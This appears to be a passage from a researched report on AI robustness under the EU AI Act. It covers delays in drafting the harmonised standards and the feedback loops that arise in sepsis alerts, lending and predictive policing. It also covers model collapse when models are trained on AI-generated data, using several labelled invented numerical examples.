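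Once CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard, the European Commission decides whether to cite it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it would use a checklist agreed with the two bodies. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources. These criteria may be hard to meet for robustness. A standard that lets each provider choose its own permitted loss leaves a lot of room for choice. Article 15(4) also requires organisational measures, such as the laboratory's agreement to announce changes, which are not properties of a product.

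### Missed deadlines and closed drafts

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and a later one in August, according to Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot report on a European Parliament research note. The Commission adopted the revised request on 23 June 2025, about ten weeks before the August deadline. As adopted, the request expires on 28 February 2027.

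The JRC attributed early delays to disagreement over which new standards the committee should write and what they should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fit together. A year later it had no plans to write its own "common specifications" in place of the standards, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

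EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard so far. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act.

The robustness standard is still a draft, and its title is uncertain. In December 2025, AESIA listed it as prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". Catalogue entries differ on how the parts of prEN 18229 are numbered and what they cover, and accuracy now has its own part. Providers who plan their tests around the draft should check its title and date as well as its number.

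Outsiders have had little chance to follow the work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated it. The group wanted the standards bodies to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal has cited it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but by then the committee has made many of the choices.

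In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, calls on the Commission to be more open about this work. Industry experts may be best placed to design a test in which laboratory results arrive late. But deciding how many more sepsis patients an alert is allowed to miss is a judgement about acceptable harm, and patients have an interest in knowing who makes it.

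### General or sector-specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a standard for all AI systems can't specify robustness in enough detail. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. One tested a kidney cancer model against deliberate manipulation of the images. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from China and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared the AUC before and after the disturbance, but the tests had little else in common. This comparison supports their argument less well under the AI Act, which would treat the manipulation as a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness. Even so, the disturbances that matter depend on what the system does, since late laboratory results can seriously affect a sepsis alert but are irrelevant to a system that grades exams.

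They propose a general standard for shared principles and vocabulary, with separate standards that list the relevant disturbances for each field. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of test methods and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute. Under the Commission's request, standards may include sector-specific requirements, but they don't have to do so for robustness. They must at least offer a range of technical options for providers to choose from. The JRC prefers general requirements, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary.

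A general standard applies to new uses immediately, and a company that sells recruitment and medical software can use one method for both. A general standard also means less work for the committee, which is already late. By 2024 the committee had listed 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act, and separate robustness standards for every sector would add many more.

Under the same general standard, however, two providers could make very different promises. One might permit a loss of 5 points when a laboratory value is missing, while another permits 15 and never tests late results, so a hospital couldn't compare their products. A sector standard could require both to test the same disturbances and meet the same minimum, but providers might then prepare their systems for the listed tests and neglect other disturbances. The proposed repository could be updated faster than a standard,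 but its methods would not be binding, and providers might suggest tests that their own products pass.

The two approaches can be combined without a new standard for every product. A general standard could require providers to fill in every part of the specification and justify their limits, while short annexes could set compulsory tests for uses whose common failures are well known. An annex for sepsis alerts could require tests with missing, late and wrongly converted laboratory results, as well as a trial at each new hospital, and set the same minimum sensitivity for every product.

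## Feedback loops through decisions and their consequences

A robustness test compares a system's outputs with recorded outcomes. Once people act on the outputs, their actions change some of those outcomes, so the records become a less reliable measure of how well the system predicts.

### An alert that works can look worse

Suppose the hypothetical sepsis alert fires early enough for treatment to prevent sepsis in 40% of the 4,500 patients it correctly identifies each year. The hospital records these 1,800 patients as non-cases because they never develop sepsis.

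| Invented figures | If treatment prevented nothing | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, sepsis | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| Alert, no sepsis | 19,000 | 20,800 |
| No alert, sepsis | 500 | 500 |
| No alert, no sepsis | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84.4% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 19.1% | 11.5% |

The measured sensitivity is 2,700 out of 3,200, or 84.4%, although the model hasn't changed. That is below the 85% minimum in the previous section's specification. More effective treatment would make the alert look even worse. If it prevented 80% of the cases, the measured sensitivity would be 900 out of 1,400, or 64%.

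A real decline in the model's performance could also produce the 84.4% figure. The drop in recorded sepsis from 5,000 cases to 3,200 suggests that treatment is working, but healthier patients or missed diagnoses would also lower the number. The effect may also be much smaller in practice. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis when hospitals introduced the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

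This loop affects even a locked system, because it distorts the test data. It also distorts the model if the provider retrains it on the same records. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes how this can happen in acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A doctor who recognises a high-risk patient may give extra fluids and prevent the injury. The training data then link a high-risk history to a healthy outcome. Validation can't detect this bias, even on data from another hospital, because doctors there also treat the patients they worry about.

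### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it and the new training data contain fewer of them |
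| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the system measures about the person | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises |
| ML model | Which records enter the training or test data | An employer finds out how well the applicants it hired perform, but learns nothing about the others |
| Outcome | The outcome that the system predicts | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

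One system can contain several loops. When a sepsis alert leads to early treatment, the treatment can prevent the sepsis that the model predicted, which is an outcome loop. If the alert also leads doctors to order more lactate tests, the patient's next score uses results that would otherwise not exist, which is a feature loop. The classification covers decisions about people, so it leaves out loops in which a model's own text becomes training data.

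Some loops arise because people deliberately adapt to a decision rule. A student might try to meet a college's admission criteria by learning more, which changes the student, or by only practising the entrance test, which changes the college's measurement of the student. Pagan and colleagues call both loops "adversarial", although the student who learns more has done nothing wrong and the college may welcome the result.

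Feedback loops can also reduce errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one simulation, the system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, but the error disappeared as the system observed what those users clicked. In another, users left when they got no recommendation, and new users were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. One group shrank from 504 users to 89. These results depend on rules the researchers chose, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are in real systems.

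### When retraining settles

A common response to changing data is to retrain the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They worked out when repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model.

Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution D. Here, the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. In each round, the provider releases a model, collects the data that result, and trains a new model on them:

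θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

The loss measures prediction error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to create gives back the same model.

A lender with a very simple model shows how this works. Let θ be the number of defaults it predicts per 100 loans. If it predicted none and charged its lowest interest rate, μ borrowers would default. The lender raises interest rates when it expects more defaults, and every default it predicts causes ε additional ones. After each round, it sets its prediction to the number it has just observed:

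θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, a lender that starts by predicting 10 defaults per 100 loans then predicts 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The predictions settle at μ/(1 − ε) = 20, with the gap to that value halving each round. With ε = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3. The next would exceed 100 defaults per 100 loans, so a real lender would have stopped lending or changed its policy long before then.

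Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

In the general case, ε limits how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. The number γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, a property called strong convexity, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks to zero if this factor is below 1. For the lender, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and the condition is ε < 1.

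Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never settles because just one of the guarantee's assumptions fails. The loss of a deep neural network is generally not strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover most of today's large models. Providers also rarely know ε. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even when all the assumptions hold, the model reaches the stable point only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice people stop retraining once the changes are small enough.

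A threshold can violate the condition because a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. Suppose one type of patient has a 30% risk of sepsis without early treatment. The sepsis alert fires when predicted risk is above 20%, and treatment after an alert prevents 40% of cases.

1. The first model predicts 30%, so the alert fires. Treatment lowers the recorded rate to 18%.
2. The second model learns this rate and predicts 18%, so the alert stays silent. The recorded rate returns to 30%.
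3. The third model predicts 30% again, and the cycle repeats.

Each model is accurate on its own training data, yet every second version gives no warning for these patients. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that alternates in the same way and has no stable point.

Training on older data as well can sometimes reduce such swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training each new model on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than using only the latest round. In the simple equation, suppose μ = 10 and ε = −1.2, so that a higher prediction lowers the outcome. Starting from 5, the predictions are 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, and the swings keep growing. If the provider instead trains on equal parts of the last two rounds' data, the predictions settle at about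 4.5. With ε = +1.2, the same method slows the growth of the predictions but doesn't stop it.

### Why a stable model can be harmful

When the lender's model settles at predicting 20 defaults, 20 borrowers default, so it would pass any test of average accuracy. But 10 of those defaults happen only because the lender raised interest rates in response to the model's predictions. The loss counts only prediction errors, and the model makes none, so retraining gives no reason to lower the rates.

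A stable model also isn't always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. For two groups, X = +1 and X = −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so it moves towards the prediction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the model with the lowest error on the data it creates has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts 64.3% for the first group, which is exactly how often the outcome occurs. The lowest-error model predicts 75%, and the outcome occurs 67.5% of the time. Its predictions are wrong on average, but its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because the more extreme prediction makes the outcome more one-sided and so easier to predict. A provider who searches for the lowest error in this sense may therefore reward a model for making people more predictable.

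If ε is small and the loss is well behaved, the two models are close, and Perdomo and colleagues give a formula for the maximum distance between them. Both can still be bad for borrowers or patients, because the provider may have left these people's interests out of the loss.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The lender in the equation at least observes what happens to its borrowers. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

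Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 600, and 540 of those repay (invented figures). The lender can count its 60 mistaken approvals but none of its mistaken rejections, so it can't tell from its records what share of the reliable borrowers it approved. That share could be anywhere from 57% (540 of 940), if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if all 400 would have defaulted.

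Retraining a lending model doesn't supply the missing data on rejected applicants. If the first model wrongly rejects every self-employed applicant, the new data contain no self-employed borrowers, and the next model has no evidence that would correct the mistake. Under the same policy, the lender can collect more data only about the kind of people it already approves. Courts that use risk scores have a similar problem, since they can find out whether someone reoffends after release only if they release that person.

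Pagan and colleagues also simulated this kind of loop, using a recommender that learned about users' interest only when it showed them the item. Its error soon disappeared for the more interested group but lasted much longer for the other group, which rarely saw the item. It eventually improved for that group only because random noise occasionally lifted some members above the threshold, which gave it data to learn from.

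The hospital has a recorded diagnosis for every patient, but some are wrong because staff may never diagnose a mild case that the alert misses. These undiagnosed cases make the alert's measured sensitivity too high, while successful treatment makes it too low. The two errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible figure doesn't prove that the records are accurate.

### Predictive policing

Missing outcomes also affect software used to decide where police patrol. PredPol, an American company, sold a method adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate in that area, the effect fades with time, and officers patrol the areas with the highest predictions. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a remark that explains the problem with borrowing this model. Seismographs are everywhere, so they detect earthquakes wherever they happen,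 whereas police find more crime where they look for it.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated rates of drug use were similar.

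That result shows the algorithm repeating an existing bias. To study a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas then grew. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation doesn't show how fast the gap would grow in a real city.

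*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the growth with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, red and black, and draws a ball each day to decide which to visit. If the officer finds a crime there, they return the ball with another of the same colour. Otherwise, they just return it.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in the red area and 11% in the black area, the officer eventually goes to the black area practically every day, whereas a fair split would send them there 52% of the time. This happens because a visit to the black area is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to the red area, and each added ball makes another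 visit to the same area more likely.

This can take a very long time, though. In this simplest urn, patrols that start evenly split would reach a nine-to-one split only after the number of black balls had grown about 30-billion-fold. The loop works faster when old records lose influence, as they do in PredPol's system. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two Oakland areas to simulate an urn that lost 1% of its balls per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on one area, which should have received only 57% of them.

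Reports from residents weaken the loop because they can come from areas where no officer is present. If discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the black area 53.6% of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives about 60% instead of the correct 57%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to its true rate.

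#### A correction for the urn

Ensign and colleagues remove the feedback loop by discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover. The more often officers visit an area, the more of its records the system discards.

Suppose officers spend 90 days in the red area and 10 in the black one, and find crime on 10% of days in each. They record nine crimes in red and one in black. The correction drops 90% of red records and 10% of black ones, leaving an average of 0.9 crimes in each area, which matches their equal crime rates. Reweighting also equalizes the counts but keeps every record. It divides each area's count by its share of visits, giving 9/0.9 = 10 for red and 1/0.1 = 10 for black.

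In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right split, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly from run to run. The corrected forecasts were still noisy. In the example above, the black area's estimate rests on a single crime with a weight of 10, so a second discovery would double it. The correction can't help with an area that officers never visit, because there are no records to reweight. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if recorded crime doesn't track true crime, and that their urn model covers only two areas.

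#### Objections and a field trial

Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it doesn't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac used no predictions that police had received, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies haven't published their raw data.

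Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument isn't specific to drug crime or to PredPol. Reports from the public are also biased if some neighbourhoods report less crime than others, and the simulated loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Her reply supports the concern about biased data better than the concern about runaway growth. Underreporting can leave a neighbourhood with too few patrols, but it creates a loop only if patrols change what people report or what officers record.

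*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst each selected 20 small target areas, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests and crimes inside the target areas were both about twice as high on the algorithm's days, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

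Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, though the random assignment makes the comparison more credible. However, the trial tested something different from the simulations. Days with the algorithm alternated with days with an analyst, and both used the same crime records. If patrols gradually distorted those records, the distortion would affect both kinds of day and largely cancel out in the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues also caution that the trial can't show whether arrests were biased in the first place, and that their conclusion may not hold for drug crime or other offences that police pursue at their discretion.

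Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. A city therefore can't assume that its loop will resemble Oakland's, or that returning to hot-spot policing would avoid one.

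### Retraining in hospitals

The evidence on clinical loops also comes mainly from simulation. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, studied models that predict death and acute kidney injury in intensive care. They used 130,000 admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). They simulated three situations:

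- A hospital uses a model and then retrains it on the resulting data.
- A hospital develops a new model after another one has already influenced care.
- A hospital uses two models at the same time, and the response to one affects the patients that the other assesses.

HealthDay (2023) reports that the model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity in the retraining scenario. If the hypothetical sepsis alert's specificity fell by 9%, from 80% to about 73%, the hospital would get roughly 6,800 more false alerts a year. None of the updating methods worked in every situation.

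The loss of specificity fits the mechanism in the sepsis example. After successful treatment, some very ill patients look like healthy ones in the records, so the retrained model separates the two groups less well. To catch as many true cases as before, the hospital has to lower the threshold, which also produces more false alerts. The size of the loss depends on how often staff act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. A simulation has to assume both, so the three scenarios don't show how much performance models lose in real hospitals.

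The second and third situations are harder for a provider to manage because the loop involves someone else's product. The sepsis alert might perform worse after the hospital buys a kidney alert, if doctors respond to kidney alerts by giving fluids that also change blood pressure. Both providers could test their own products thoroughly and still miss this.

### Remedies and their costs

Article 15(4) requires providers to address feedback loops with suitable measures but doesn't name any. The first step is to know whom a prediction has affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track these people. For the sepsis alert, the log should record each alert, whether anyone saw it, and what treatment followed. But a log alone doesn't recover the missing information. If the hospital excluded every patient with an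 alert from the test data, it would have only the 500 missed cases left and would measure a sensitivity of zero.

#### Randomised exploration

A lender can learn about rejected applicants by approving some of them at random. To use invented figures again, a lender that rejects 40,000 people a year could approve 1,000 of them and estimate their repayment rate to within about three percentage points. If 40% default and each default costs €2,000, the experiment costs €800,000 before any income from interest. The borrowers who default are also left with debt and damaged credit records. The lender can reduce the harm by offering smaller loans or choosing applicants just below its approval threshold, but it then learns less about larger loans or about other rejected applicants.

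A hospital could learn what happens without sepsis alerts by randomly withholding some of them. Suppose it hides 2% of alerts. That affects 470 patients a year, 90 of whom are heading for sepsis, and treatment after an alert would have prevented 36 of those cases. Unless doctors spot the signs themselves, the hospital would be letting 36 patients a year develop a life-threatening illness to collect data unaffected by the alerts. This might be defensible while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but it's hard to justify once the hospital has good evidence that they do.

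Extra testing is less dangerous because it doesn't deny anyone treatment. The hospital could take blood cultures from a random sample of patients without an alert, which would reveal some of the missed cases. But only 500 of the 76,500 patients without an alert have sepsis, so 1,000 extra tests would find about seven cases, and the resulting estimate of 500 missed cases would have a standard error of about 200. Testing a larger share of the patients just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for this, would find more cases per test.

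#### Untouched comparison groups

A hospital can also keep a whole group of patients free of the system's influence. The test at a new hospital described in the previous section does this for about five months by hiding the alerts from staff. Withholding alerts is easiest to justify before release, because nobody loses a service they already had. Alternatively, the hospital can introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order, so that the later wards serve as a comparison and every ward eventually gets them.

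Such a group stays untouched only if doctors don't bring new habits from wards that have the alert. It also needs to be large, because a ward with 2,000 admissions a year has about 100 sepsis cases, which gives a standard error of three percentage points for a sensitivity of 90%. Once the last ward has the alert, the comparison ends, and the old results become less relevant as patients and treatments change. A permanent comparison group would avoid that, but its patients would never get a possibly useful alert.

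#### Reweighting and causal models

Reweighting uses existing data. If staff respond to some alerts and not to others, the hospital could give more weight to the untreated patients so that they represent similar patients who were treated. This requires every type of patient to have some chance of going untreated. If doctors always treat a type of patient, there are no untreated records to reweight, and if they treat it 99% of the time, the estimate would depend on a few records with a weight of 100 each. Doctors also dismiss alerts for patients who look well to them, and if the records don't show why a patient looked well, the weighted comparison will be biased.

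Causal models try to predict what would happen with and without treatment. In the simplest version, the hospital corrects its figures for a known treatment effect. If treatment prevents 40% of cases, the 2,700 recorded cases with an alert would have been 2,700/0.6 = 4,500 without treatment, and the sensitivity is 90% again. If the hospital assumes 40% but treatment really prevents 20%, it records 3,600 cases, converts them to 6,000, and overestimates the sensitivity at 92.3%.

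An ordinary model can misrepresent the effects of treatments even when it takes them as inputs. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* examined an intensive-care model whose inputs included fluids and furosemide, a drug that increases urine production. Comparing patients with similar predicted risk, the researchers found that both treatments slightly reduced later kidney injury. But the model associated them with higher risk, probably because doctors gave them to sicker patients. The model was still useful for prediction, but a doctor who read it as advice about treatment would have wrongly concluded that fluids and furosemide raised the risk.

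*Orthogonal prediction of counterfactual outcomes* compares several methods for such questions, including inverse weighting, and applies them to the decision to start kidney replacement therapy, an invasive treatment for severe kidney injury. Causal methods like these usually assume that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But a doctor's impression that a patient "looks bad" may influence both without being recorded. A randomised trial doesn't need that assumption, so even a small one can be a useful check on the model.

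Providers can also simulate a loop before release, which exposes no one to harm. *FairSense* (2025) does this for long-term fairness, and its cases include a predictive policing system. The simulation has to specify how patrols affect the discovery of crime, or how doctors respond to an alert, which the provider usually doesn't know yet. The provider can still run the simulation with a range of values to find out which would make the loop grow, and therefore what to measure first after release.

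## Feedback loops through generated content and user approval

A generative model, which produces text or images, can change its future training data directly, whereas a sepsis alert does so through what doctors do. People publish the model's output, and developers collect it to train later models. User ratings create another loop. Developers train a model to give answers that people approve of, people rate the new answers, and developers use those ratings in the next round of training.

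### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose the sepsis alert's provider trains a model to write artificial patient notes, so that it can share examples without exposing real patients. In the real notes, 90% of sepsis patients have a fever, 9% have a normal temperature and 1% have an abnormally low one (invented figures). The first model has learned these shares exactly. The provider then repeats two steps:

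1. The current model writes 100 notes.
2. The provider trains a new model on those notes alone, and the new model learns exactly the shares they contain.

The chance that none of the first 100 notes describes a low temperature is 0.99^100, or 37%. If none does, the next model gives low temperatures a share of zero and never writes about one, so no later model can learn about them either. If some notes do describe low temperatures, they could still disappear in the next round in the same way.

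| Temperature (invented figures) | Share in real notes | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 90% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Normal | 9% | 0.01% | 5% | 19% |
| Low | 1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |

The models have no bias against low temperatures. If the provider ran all ten rounds many times, the average share of low temperatures would still be 1%, because the runs that kept them would end with about 6% on average. Low temperatures disappear from the other runs because a share can recover from any low value except zero. If the rounds continue long enough, only one type of patient remains, and in nine out of ten runs it is the type with a fever.

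A larger sample preserves rarer signs, but it can still miss the rarest. With 10,000 notes per round, low temperatures would almost certainly still appear after ten rounds, but a sign that occurs in one patient in 10,000 would have the same 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of degeneration "model collapse". In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less. Sampling is the main cause, but a model may also be too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two separate groups. The training procedure can add errors too.

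Researchers tested the effect of training on generated text using a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real text. The first model scored 34, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Without the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

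Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced. The temperature example therefore explains why rare facts vanish, but not why new errors appear.

### Keeping the original data

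Developers who collect new text usually keep the old text too. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it, using language models with 9 to 125 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so none of the data in this experiment was written by people.

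Part of the advantage could have come from more data. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let an entirely synthetic collection grow at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a model that only estimates an average. Let E be the expected squared error of the first estimate, which comes from real data. Each later batch scatters around the latest estimate. If it replaces the old data, it adds another full E. If the provider keeps everything, batch number i makes up only 1/i of the data, so it moves the estimate by only 1/i as much and adds E/i²:

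- Replacing the data: error after n rounds = E × n
- Keeping all data: error after n rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65 × E

After ten rounds, the error is 10E in one case and 1.55E in the other. With the growing synthetic collection, the error is E × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which reaches 2.93E after ten rounds and grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove corresponding results for linear regression.

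A limit on the error doesn't protect every rare feature. In one experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when all the data was kept, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because the increase had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they take the loss of rare data seriously. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2024 reply, so their assessment isn't independent.

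*Context Collapse* (2026), however, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) says that mixing real and synthetic data may not be enough, and that developers may need fresh real data in every round. Both points are consistent with the limit on the error, because a model's error can stay constant from round to round and still be higher than it would have been with clean data. A developer could therefore pay for more data and get no improvement, even if the model never collapses.

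### Filtered and verified data

Developers can also filter synthetic data before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a cycle in which a model generates data, a verifier (a person or another model) accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on what remains. They prove for linear regression that this cycle can reduce error at first, because the verifier adds knowledge the model lacked. In the long run, however, the model converges on the verifier's own estimate.

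In an invented example, the true average temperature of sepsis patients is 38.0 °C, but the verifier accepts notes as if it were 38.4. The first model, trained on data from few patients, estimates 37.2. If each round halves the gap between the estimate and the verifier's figure, the next four estimates are 37.8, 38.1, 38.25 and 38.33. The error falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in two rounds and then rises towards 0.4. A provider who stopped testing after two rounds would expect the improvement to continue.

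Yi and colleagues found a similar early improvement with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, and a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic-looking 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Training without a filter made the images much worse. The loop therefore passed on part of what the verifier had learned from real images, rather than creating new information. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued early or even declined.

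Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare cases. The digit verifier more often rejected the kinds of images that were harder to generate, and a verifier of patient notes might similarly reject a note about a sepsis patient with a low temperature as implausible.

In a test with news summaries, Yi and colleagues trained a model on only the one-eighth of generated summaries that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they didn't collapse but fluctuated around the starting value for 15 rounds. The filter had the unusual advantage of a correct answer to compare with each summary. In mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that training on a constant amount of filtered data per round first improved the model and then made it worse. Increasing the amount each round usually avoided the decline.

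The origin of synthetic data may matter more than the fact that it is synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model draws only on stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that lack a stable source.

### AI text on the real web

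The web is the largest source of text for training language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the web already involves AI. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for the detection software's errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

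| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central | 27.5% |

These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a training set, because a page counts as AI text even if a person wrote it and a model revised it, and because developers choose and weight their sources. A developer who favours well-linked sites would take in less AI text than one who uses everything. Older human-written text also remains available, so the web is more like the experiments that kept their data than those that deleted it.

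*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports the argument that model collapse could come earlier and be more severe in smaller languages, because models are trained on so little text in them. The lower share of AI text on pages without English is only partly reassuring, because it is an average over many languages, and a language with few pages has less human text to offset what models add.

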